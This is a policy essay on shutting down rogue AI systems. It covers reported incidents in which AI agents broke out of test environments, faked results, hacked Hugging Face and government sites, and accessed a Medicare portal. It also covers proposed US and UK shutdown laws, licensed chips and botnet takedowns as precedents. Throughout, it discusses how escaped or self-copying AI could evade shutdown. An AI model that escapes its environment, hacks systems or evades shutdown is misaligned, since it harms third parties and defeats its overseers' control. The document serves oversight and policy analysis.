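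The software company MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt anything from a single request to a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials that agents need. A business could use it on its own agents, but not on a system that somebody else was running.

Companies can also stop training new models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold, according to an excerpt on the blog thezvi. He said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

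### What about the other escapes?

The other known escapes did less damage, and developers were often slow to find them. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* attributes that date to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

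Siew (2026) reports in *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* that OpenAI did not discover the access until August and emailed a general inbox at an Australian government agency on 10 September. That was 84 days after the event. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long and promised "legal consequences". OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

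The models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal evaluation, so by August there was probably nothing left for a cyber weapon to stop. But a faster warning would have let the Australian government secure its website sooner.

According to Siew, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also "meddled" with US government websites in the preceding months. OpenAI said its technology had behaved in "unexpected and concerning ways", but that the incidents were not security breaches. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios.

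These cases look like a recurring problem in how companies test their models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in METR's collection, including agents faking results and agents breaking out of test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranks the Hugging Face incident as the most severe its models have caused.

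Governments have mostly responded after incidents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, and members of Congress have drafted bills on frontier AI.

### What if people are directing the system?

An operator who uses an AI system to attack others doesn't want it stopped, but may not own the computers it runs on.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, closing the group's accounts as it found them and warning victims.

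Closing the accounts cut the group off from the model and stopped the deployment that Anthropic knew about, without anyone breaking into a computer in China. But the spies kept whatever they had already stolen, and they could open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model.

In a similar case, the security company Gambit reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to steal a large amount of data from Mexican government agencies over about a month. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved. This withdrew the hacker's access to Claude but could not recover the data.

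An attack on Taiwan in August 2026 reportedly used open-source agent software, the program that gives a model its tools and passes it instructions, and may have been harder to shut down. Attackers can keep their own copy of open-source software, so no company can withdraw it. They still need a model. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts in the other two cases, but this does not work if attackers run an open-weight model on machines they control.

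### Would a government tool have ended any of these sooner?

The table sets each case against the three conditions for a useful offensive tool.

| Case | Located in time? | No host would act? | Tool would work and do less damage? | Would it have shortened the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | No; OpenAI acted within hours of the alert | Doubtful; OpenAI's network also served other work | No |
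| Australian portal, June 2026 | No | No; OpenAI did not know | No target left by August | No |
| US government websites, 2026 | Unclear | No sign of it | Unlikely; the harm appears small | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic and Meta tests | Unclear | No; the developers ran the tests | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes, by Anthropic | No; Anthropic closed the accounts | Perhaps, against the spies' own servers | Perhaps slightly |
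| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Too late to prevent the theft | No; Anthropic banned the accounts | Perhaps, against the hacker's own computers | Only if someone had noticed sooner |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | Unclear | Depends on where the model ran | Unclear | Possibly |

OpenAI did not meet the second condition, even though it took no action for more than a week. It did not act because it did not know what was happening, and a government with the same information would not have known either. Once a government did know, it could have called OpenAI.

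While the attack was under way, part of it appeared to come from Modal, a cloud company whose services the agents had used to launch it. Modal explained in a statement that the agents had been inside one customer's application, which was public and designed to run code that anyone submitted. The platform itself was secure. A government that attacked Modal based only on where the attack appeared to come from would have disrupted a bystander and left the models running at OpenAI. Hugging Face instead contacted Modal and got the agents locked out.

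The two Claude cases offer slightly more support for offensive tools, because the attackers had their own computers, which Anthropic could not shut down. A government might have interrupted the theft, or made it harder for the group to start again, by disabling those computers. But this would have been an operation against human hackers, which some governments already carry out, and it would not have required a tool designed for rogue AI.

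These cases are poor evidence about the situation that worries supporters of offensive tools most, in which a host refuses to shut the system down. In nearly all of them, the model ran on computers whose owner wanted it stopped as soon as the owner found out. This is partly because people learn about such incidents from developers who investigate their own models and publish what they find. A gang running an open-weight model in a friendly country would not publish its findings. The cases therefore show that willing hosts can stop these systems, though often late, but not how often a host would refuse.

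The Hugging Face attack may not be a good guide to stopping more capable systems either. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents made little effort to hide from people, and the models stayed on OpenAI's computers. If the models had copied themselves elsewhere before 19 July, OpenAI could have shut down every computer it owned without ending the incident.

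## Can a government order the system switched off instead?

A shutdown order requires the host to switch the system off, so nobody has to break in, and a court can review the decision afterwards. Such an order would have changed little in the incidents so far. It would matter more if a host knew what its system was doing but hesitated to stop it, perhaps because the host disputed the danger or stood to lose a lot of money.

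As of early December 2026, no US law specifically lets officials order an AI model switched off, though members of Congress have proposed several that would. In June the US Commerce Department achieved something similar with export controls, which Congress did not write with AI in mind. In Britain, MPs and peers have tried to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill.

### What would the AI Kill Switch Act do?

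Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, but the bill's text is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the attack.

The bill would first make sure that companies can stop their models. Within 90 days of its becoming law, the cybersecurity agency CISA would have to write rules requiring them to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account and shut the model down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring a series of steps matched to the severity of the risk:

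1. Slow the model down, or limit its users or computing power.
2. Disable a particular capability.
3. Suspend the model.
4. Shut it down.

Companies might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have to weigh the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would issue the emergency order itself after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

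- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

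The Secretary therefore cannot issue an emergency order based only on a prediction of harm. But only one item on the list requires damage, and the definition of loss of control is far broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. An agent that faked a test result to get a better score would arguably meet the broader definition. The main limit on the Secretary is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

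The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but does not define structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, so the company's lawyers could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government would presumably have replied that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out of the test environment. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill.

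A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance, by inspection if necessary. Preserving the weights helps investigators, but it means the order contains the system without neutralising it.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must keep obeying the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a request not answered by then counts as refused. A company that received a mistaken order could therefore spend a week offline before getting an answer. Companies can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

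Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. That is about $1.4 million a day, so a company near the threshold could not afford to defy an order for long. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and might prefer to pay, but the government could then ask a court to enforce the order.

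A covered company must also sell access to a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. This covers the leading developers but leaves out criminal gangs and most cloud companies that only rent out machines. The requirement that companies be able to stop a model might have helped in July, when OpenAI took ten days after the alert to find the last version of its research model. The reporting rule would not have helped much, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the government.

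### How do the other American bills compare?

Three broader bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed emergency procedure, at least in the version that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Representative Lori Trahan has since published a revision. The July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model evading control.

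The procedure has two stages. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the Secretary can skip advance notice if there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the government must show adequate evidence. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it for as long as the danger lasts, with fresh findings each time. Courts can review a final order. Until one is issued, they can review the provisional order only if the developer claims that the law is unconstitutional. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could face ten years in prison.

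This would let the government act before anyone was hurt, which the Kill Switch Act mostly would not, but the threatened harm would have to be much larger than under that Act. It would also cover models that a company is still developing or using internally. Independent auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

But the July text covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Developers keep getting the same capability with less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The Kill Switch Act handles this better because CISA would have to update its definitions every year.

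Another clause in the July text makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the government apparently could not hack into an American laboratory to stop its model without going through this process. The clause would probably not protect a copy that had escaped to someone else's server, since the developer would no longer be deploying or using it.

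Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test.

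The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" when they published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might do more good than the emergency power, because nearly all of OpenAI's delay came before it noticed the attack. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

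| Bill | Who could act | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, through CISA | After a covered incident | Introduced 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced 23 July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Before release, by withholding approval | Introduced 3 December |
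| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | "Serious and immediate danger" | Discussion draft |

None of the four is law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft's threshold for blocking a model is over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.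 The July FRONTIER text uses the same figures, so the threshold cannot explain the difference. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has agreed to revise the draft.

### What have British politicians proposed?

The American bills are mainly about developers. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also covers data centres. It would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of the AI systems it uses or deploys. Eleven other MPs backed it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent.

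The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. The power would apply whether the system had acted on its own or on someone's instructions, so it could cover systems used by criminals as well as escaped ones.

Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communication channels for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. The Kill Switch Act does not spell out these sensible requirements. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power.

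If officials reasonably believed that an operator was breaking these rules, or was about to, the regulations could let them close the premises, turn off the systems themselves, or "take any other action necessary" to control the risk. That might include entering the systems remotely, which would be an offensive cyber operation inside Britain with a legal basis. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

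The amendment's wording might prevent the minister from using the power against a research model that escaped during testing. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and such a model might be available to neither.

The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June, and the bill reached the Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised clause, which appears in the *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The new clause covers systems "operating from data centres", which largely fixes the problem. However, to stop a system that was not in wide use, the minister might have to shut down the whole data centre. The clause also places duties on AI providers and adds prison terms of up to two years.

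As of 21 August the clause was waiting for debate in Grand Committee, where peers cannot force a vote. The government may think it does not need the clause. As introduced in November 2025, the bill already let ministers give binding directions to regulated organisations on national security grounds. That power could cover some shutdowns, but it does not require anyone to practise them.

### What happened with Claude Fable?

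The closest thing to a shutdown order so far came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public. The Commerce Department, concerned about the model's hacking abilities, used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to it. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States, and Anthropic could not easily check every user's citizenship. In practice, the order required Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

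Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, objects to how the government made the decision. He says the government was caught by surprise and put together a heavy-handed response, using potentially legally questionable powers and giving the company no due process. He thinks whether the decision itself was right depends on how serious the underlying vulnerability was. He wants Congress to pass a proper framework.

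The episode shows that the government can quickly restrict a willing company's model without breaking into its systems. But the order restricted who could use Fable, and may not have stopped Anthropic from running it. If a model were attacking other companies from inside its developer's network, as OpenAI's did, a ban on foreign users would not stop it.

Bullock also argues that federal agencies cannot build the expertise for complicated regulation in days or even months, so they should start now. The same applies to shutdown orders, because an official deciding at night whether to switch off a model that hospitals use will need people who can judge the evidence and know whom to call. Preparing to issue orders could also help in many more incidents than preparing only to break into systems.

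### Would it help to know who rents the computers?

A shutdown order has to name somebody. If a rogue system rents computers under a false name, the cloud company can still close the account, but investigators will find it harder to trace the operator or any other accounts.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, using details such as names, addresses and means of payment. The companies would also have to report foreign customers training large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

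Checks like these would make it harder for an escaped system to rent computers by itself, at least until AI models can reliably pass them. Criminals can get around the checks more easily, by using stolen identities or paying a real person to open the account.

The checks also would not detect a system that got in through an honest customer, as the agents did at Modal during the Hugging Face attack. A copy of that customer's passport would not have helped Modal find OpenAI.

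Cloud companies may do better to combine identity checks with monitoring of how much computing each customer uses. They should phone an unknown customer who suddenly rents a hundred data-centre chips, though monitoring will work less well as hacking agents need fewer chips. Customers who object to the checks can also switch to providers in countries without them.

### Could chips switch themselves off?

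In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building some of this control into the chips themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, describes a security module on each advanced AI chip that could check for a valid operating licence, a digitally signed file that expires. If the owner didn't renew the licence, the chip would stop doing useful work. Leading chips already had many of the necessary features, but these needed much stronger protection against owners trying to bypass them.

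A licence could stop a rogue system without anyone entering its machines. The issuer might not even have to find the system, if it renewed licences only for owners who could show that they still controlled their chips. Shutdown orders and offensive tools both fail if the system can't be found. But licences would be much less useful against a system on hacked servers, because the owners would probably keep renewing them without knowing that anything was wrong.

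It might also be slow. Suppose licences last 30 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly. If the issuer stopped renewing them, the chips would keep working for 15 days on average, while each copy in the Palisade experiments needed an hour or less to make another copy. One-day licences would cut the average to 12 hours. But if the issuer's servers then failed for more than a day, every licensed chip would stop, including those that hospitals and banks were using.

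Since 2024, American policymakers have put more effort into a less ambitious measure, chips that report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips for export, mainly to catch smugglers. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location, but neither the software nor the checks in the bill would make a chip stop working.

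Even so, the idea has alarmed buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold there had backdoors. Nvidia denied it, and its chief security officer wrote that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. That risk is greater if the target is a rogue AI with hacking skills, which could steal the key for signing licences and use it to renew its own licence or switch off everyone else's chips.

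The Chinese concern is reasonable. If Washington issued the licences, it could shut down another country's hospitals, companies or AI laboratories by declining to renew them, and nobody abroad could be sure it would do so only in an emergency involving a rogue AI. Countries that worried about this would buy unlicensed chips, probably Chinese ones, and the licences would cover less of the world's hardware.

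Supporters can reply that several countries could hold the keys together. Suppose that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each held one:

- If any one of them could renew a licence, no country could switch off the chips alone, but one friendly government could keep a dangerous system running.
- If all three had to agree to renew, any one of them could switch off the chips by refusing.
- If two of the three had to agree, neither problem would arise, but two governments would have to act together to stop the chips, and perhaps do so within hours.

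Sharing the keys therefore reasonably addresses the fear that one country will abuse them, but it makes the licence slower to use in an emergency. It also does little for a country that holds no key, and China would be unlikely to accept any arrangement that didn't give it one. Licensed chips might be worth having among allies, but they would be a poor way to reach a host whose government had refused to cooperate.

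### What can't an order reach?

Orders work best against large companies in the country that issues them, or companies that do too much business there to risk disobeying. A host in an unwilling country can ignore an American or British order, and its own government may protect it. Other governments can still press for cooperation, block payments or ask internet providers to cut the connection. An offensive tool adds the most when all of these measures fail, but that is also when using it is most likely to cause a conflict.

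When a rogue AI system is running on hacked machines, the owners would usually help if they knew. But a government cannot serve an order on thousands of small businesses before it has identified them, and many would not know how to remove the system. Internet providers can disconnect some of the machines, and courts can sometimes issue warrants that let police access them remotely.

Privately owned hardware falls outside most of these proposals too. A gang with a rack of processors in a warehouse has no cloud account to close, and its revenue would be far below the Kill Switch Act's threshold. Police can seize the processors if they find the warehouse and it is in their jurisdiction. Chips that need a licence to run might eventually help, but the chips already in use would keep working without one.

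Open-weight models are the hardest to shut down. An order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would cover modified copies of a model as well as the original, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them. The developer could take down the download page, but someone who had already downloaded the weights could keep running the model or put it online again somewhere else. Government hackers could not solve this either, because they could not find every copy.

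## What do botnet takedowns show about disabling hostile systems?

Police have been disabling botnets for years, even though shutdown orders rarely reach the hacked machines that make them up. They usually do this through a takedown, which means seizing, redirecting or cleaning the machines a hostile network depends on.

Botnet takedowns are the best record of states disabling machines whose owners did not know anything was wrong. Many count as offensive cyber operations, though a judge usually approves them.

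### How does a takedown work?

In most botnets, each infected machine regularly contacts a controlling server for instructions. A typical takedown exploits this in four stages:

1. Investigators map the network. They work out which servers give the orders, which internet addresses lead to them and roughly how many machines are infected.
2. Police seize those servers and addresses, or redirect the traffic to servers of their own.
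3. The police servers tell the infected machines to stop running the malicious software (malware) or to delete it.
4. Police and internet providers notify the owners, who still have to fix whatever let the malware in.

The criminals behind a botnet have already broken into the victims' computers, and their malware often obeys whoever holds the controlling server. Police who take control of that server therefore don't need to find a new way into every machine. They may get control from a hosting company under a warrant or by hacking. When the United States and its partners took down the QakBot botnet in 2023, the attorney general, Merrick Garland, said they had "hacked Qakbot's infrastructure", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

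Seizing a botnet's servers may not be enough to disable it. Coreflood, a program that recorded keystrokes to steal bank details, kept running and collecting data even when its servers did not answer. In April 2011 a court therefore let the US government replace those servers with its own and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* describes this as the first such action in the country.

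Preparation usually takes much longer than the takedown. Hackers working for the Chinese government used a program called PlugX to steal information from Windows computers. A French security company, Sekoia, found the server controlling it in September 2023, and French police had taken control of the server by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. Europol told CyberScoop that work on the August 2026 takedown of the Sality botnet went back to 2017. Governments could presumably move faster in an emergency, but they would still need to map the network.

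### What happened to the networks afterwards?

| Operation | Machines infected | Who took part | Legal basis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, April 2011 | More than 2 million over nearly a decade | United States | Civil restraining order; search and seizure warrants | US infections fell by nearly 90 percent |
| TrickBot, autumn 2020 | More than 1 million since 2016 | Microsoft and other companies; separately, US Cyber Command | Civil court order for Microsoft; military operation for Cyber Command | Top of one company's malware list by May 2021 |
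| Emotet, January 2021 | About 1.6 million | US, Canada, France, Germany, Netherlands and UK, with help from Lithuania, Sweden and Ukraine | Each country's own powers, including a US search warrant | Back in almost ten months |
| QakBot, August 2023 | More than 700,000 | US, France, Germany, Netherlands, UK, Romania and Latvia | US court orders, with action by police elsewhere | Police targeted it again in May 2025 |
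| KV botnet, December 2023 | Hundreds of routers in the US | United States | Court warrants | Main network collapsed; a related one recovered by June 2026 |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | Thousands, including about 4,258 US computers and networks | France and United States | Nine US warrants; French police powers | FBI still investigating the hackers |
| Operation Endgame, November 2026 | At least 25,000 by one of the three programs targeted | Nine countries | Seizures by police in each country | Too recent to tell |

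Coreflood was the most complete success. The stop command worked only temporarily, but while the program was idle its operators could not update it, so antivirus software caught up. The FBI and internet providers also identified victims and told them to clean their machines. Together these efforts cut the US part of the botnet by nearly 90 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*. Coreflood had infected about 2,000 of the 14,000 computers at one hospital network. Once it stopped running, staff could investigate and repair the damage without rushing to prevent further losses.

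The Coreflood takedown shows that containment can work even when the malware is still there. But it depended on a weakness in an old program. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that Coreflood did not check who had sent a command, while many newer botnets did.

TrickBot is the most relevant case for anyone proposing offensive tools, because a military hacking unit took part. *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reports that Microsoft obtained a federal court order on 6 October 2020 by arguing that the criminals were abusing its trademark. US Cyber Command had already begun a separate operation, which the security company Intel 471 first detected on 22 September. Somebody sent infected machines altered settings that disrupted their contact with the servers controlling them. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft*,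 reports attributed this to Cyber Command, but the US government had not officially commented.

By 18 October, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. TrickBot's operators set up replacements, so Microsoft went back to court for further orders. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reports that a few controlling servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan were still responding to infected machines. Over the next 11 months, the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the company found that TrickBot was the most common malware family in May, June and September 2021.

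According to CyberScoop, Cyber Command intended only to disrupt the botnet temporarily, weeks before a presidential election. It may well have succeeded, though the two campaigns overlapped so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Neither got rid of the botnet. Intel 471 had warned that the operators could easily build a new one even if every infected machine were cleaned.

The Emotet takedown was more thorough. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with their own file, which infected machines downloaded as a routine update. The file cut those machines off from the criminals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The police followed up with a mass uninstall on 25 April 2021, but Emotet was back less than seven months later, as The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement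 mass-uninstall operation* reports. Ladutska and colleagues noticed that TrickBot, which had survived its own takedown, was spreading it.

Police often have to return to the same target. Operation Endgame is a multinational campaign against the programs that criminals use to get into computers. Its May 2025 phase went after new variants and successor groups that had emerged after earlier takedowns, and its targets included QakBot and TrickBot, according to SecuringIndustry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*.

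The newest phase, announced on 12 November 2026, took down 235 servers and 257 internet domains (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The servers included 102 linked to StealC, a program that steals passwords. Police had already targeted StealC in June (Eurojust, 2026, *Operation Endgame continues*). Either its operators rebuilt within five months or the June operation missed part of the network.

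These takedowns were still useful, even though the botnets recovered. Emotet's potential victims had most of a year without it, and police can use a takedown to recover stolen passwords and collect evidence for arrests. But a government planning for rogue AI should expect a takedown to stop the system only temporarily if the people behind it are still free.

### What if a state is running the network?

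The KV botnet belonged to hackers working for the Chinese government, whom security companies call Volt Typhoon. They used hacked routers in American homes and small offices to hide the source of their attacks on critical infrastructure. The FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of these routers and blocked them from contacting the botnet, but restarting a router would undo the block, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

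A judge signed the first warrant on 6 December 2023, and from 8 to 11 December the hackers tried to break back into about 2,100 NetGear firewalls, roughly a third of all devices of that type online. *KV-botnet*, from Black Lotus Labs at the network company Lumen, describes how Lumen then blocked traffic to the hackers' old and replacement servers. The main part of the botnet never fully recovered.

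A related network, JDY, which the hackers used to look for targets, shrank from around 1,500 devices to about 650 by mid-January 2024. According to Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, it had more than 1,500 again by June 2026, including makes of device it had not used before.

In November 2024 another company, SecurityScorecard, reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the KV botnet itself. This seems to contradict Lumen's account, but the two companies may have been describing much the same network. SC Media's *Dismantled Volt Typhoon botnet's restoration underway* gives "JDYFJ" as another name for the network SecurityScorecard was tracking, and that network included the same Cisco models that had made up JDY.

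A larger Chinese botnet, Raptor Train, ran for more than four years before the FBI disrupted it in September 2024. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, describes a "discover, disrupt, rebuild, and hack cycle" and doubts that Beijing will give up such useful networks. Uren still thinks they are worth disrupting, which seems right because hackers who spend a week recovering routers have less time to attack anyone else.

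China did not have to admit that the KV botnet was its own, and the FBI cleaned only routers in the United States. An operation inside a Chinese data centre would be quite different, even if the technical work were similar.

### Can police enter a victim's computer without asking?

In 2011 American prosecutors dealt with the Coreflood botnet partly through a civil lawsuit against 13 unnamed defendants. They wanted to reach infected machines across the country, but Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let a magistrate judge issue warrants only for property in the judge's own district, one of 94 in the United States.

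An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2016 made this much easier. A judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can now authorise a remote search of computers outside that district in two situations:

- Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or its data is.
- The investigation concerns unlawful damage to computers, and the damaged machines are in five or more districts.

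The second provision fits botnets very closely. In the PlugX operation, a single district, the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, issued all nine warrants, which the FBI used to delete the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

The Justice Department defended the amendment by saying that it changed where prosecutors could apply for a warrant and did not alter the constitutional limits on searches. Senator Ron Wyden, who tried to block it, objected that a single warrant from one judge could let the government hack thousands or even millions of computers. In a botnet case, most of those computers belong to victims.

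In the Coreflood case, the government could send commands to infected computers without the owners' permission, as eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data* notes. Owners could opt out once the FBI had identified them, but few people probably wanted to keep a program that was stealing from their bank accounts. The lack of permission would be a stronger objection if the owners were using the software that the police wanted to stop.

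Remote commands can also disrupt the machines they run on. The FBI tested its KV commands on the relevant router models and also tested its PlugX commands, and concluded that neither affected the machines' legitimate functions. Such tests are practical when a botnet runs on a few types of router or one operating system, but they would be harder for an AI system spread across business servers with different setups.

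Owners of infected computers may not find out for months. The government obtained its first PlugX warrant in August 2024 but delayed public disclosure until January 2025, according to The Record. Some secrecy is justified because a public announcement would warn the hackers. But owners who don't know about the infection can't check for other problems, and the police don't usually check for them. The Emotet and QakBot operations, for example, did not remove any other malware from victims' machines.

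QakBot infected 700,000 computers, of which more than 200,000 were in the United States and nearly half a million were elsewhere. The FBI used its servers to instruct infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere" to download the uninstaller, although only six other countries had joined the operation. A US judge cannot make that lawful under the laws of all the other countries. Their governments probably tolerated it because the FBI was removing malware that nobody wanted. They would be less tolerant of a foreign agency stopping an AI system that a local company might be running on purpose.

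The case for these operations is strong when the police change only the malware, test the commands first and tell the computers' owners soon afterwards. Governments could apply the same conditions to a rogue AI system on hacked machines. The amended Rule 41 might already cover some American cases, since an AI system that breaks into servers damages computers much as a botnet does. Judges would still have to decide how the rule applies when no human intended the attack.

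### How similar is a rogue AI system to a botnet?

Some rogue AI systems would have a controlling server or something similar. Suppose a gang installs agent software on 10,000 hacked office computers, and the software relies on a model running on 20 rented servers for every decision. Those servers play the same role as Emotet's controllers, so if the police seize them, the office computers will have nothing to direct them.

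If every machine has its own copy of the model, there is no central system to seize. Each copy could keep running on its own, as Coreflood did when its servers stopped responding, and unlike Coreflood, it could also change its plans.

Takedowns have succeeded against botnets that had no single controlling server. In May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation dismantled Glassworm, a botnet with four control channels, one of which used a blockchain. They had to disrupt all four at the same time, according to TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products*.

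The Sality botnet had no central server whose traffic could be redirected, because its infected machines passed instructions to one another. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and other agencies, isolated more than 15,000 infected machines from the operator and from each other. Police in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania also acted against domains linked to the botnet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

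The operation against Sality succeeded because the malware could not change, so it is less encouraging evidence for dealing with an AI system that has spread than it first appears. Sality trusted any machine that communicated in the right way, and its operator had no practical way to update it. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes its behaviour as unchanged from 20 years earlier, so every weakness was permanent. The operation also left the malware on the infected machines, and their owners still have to remove it.

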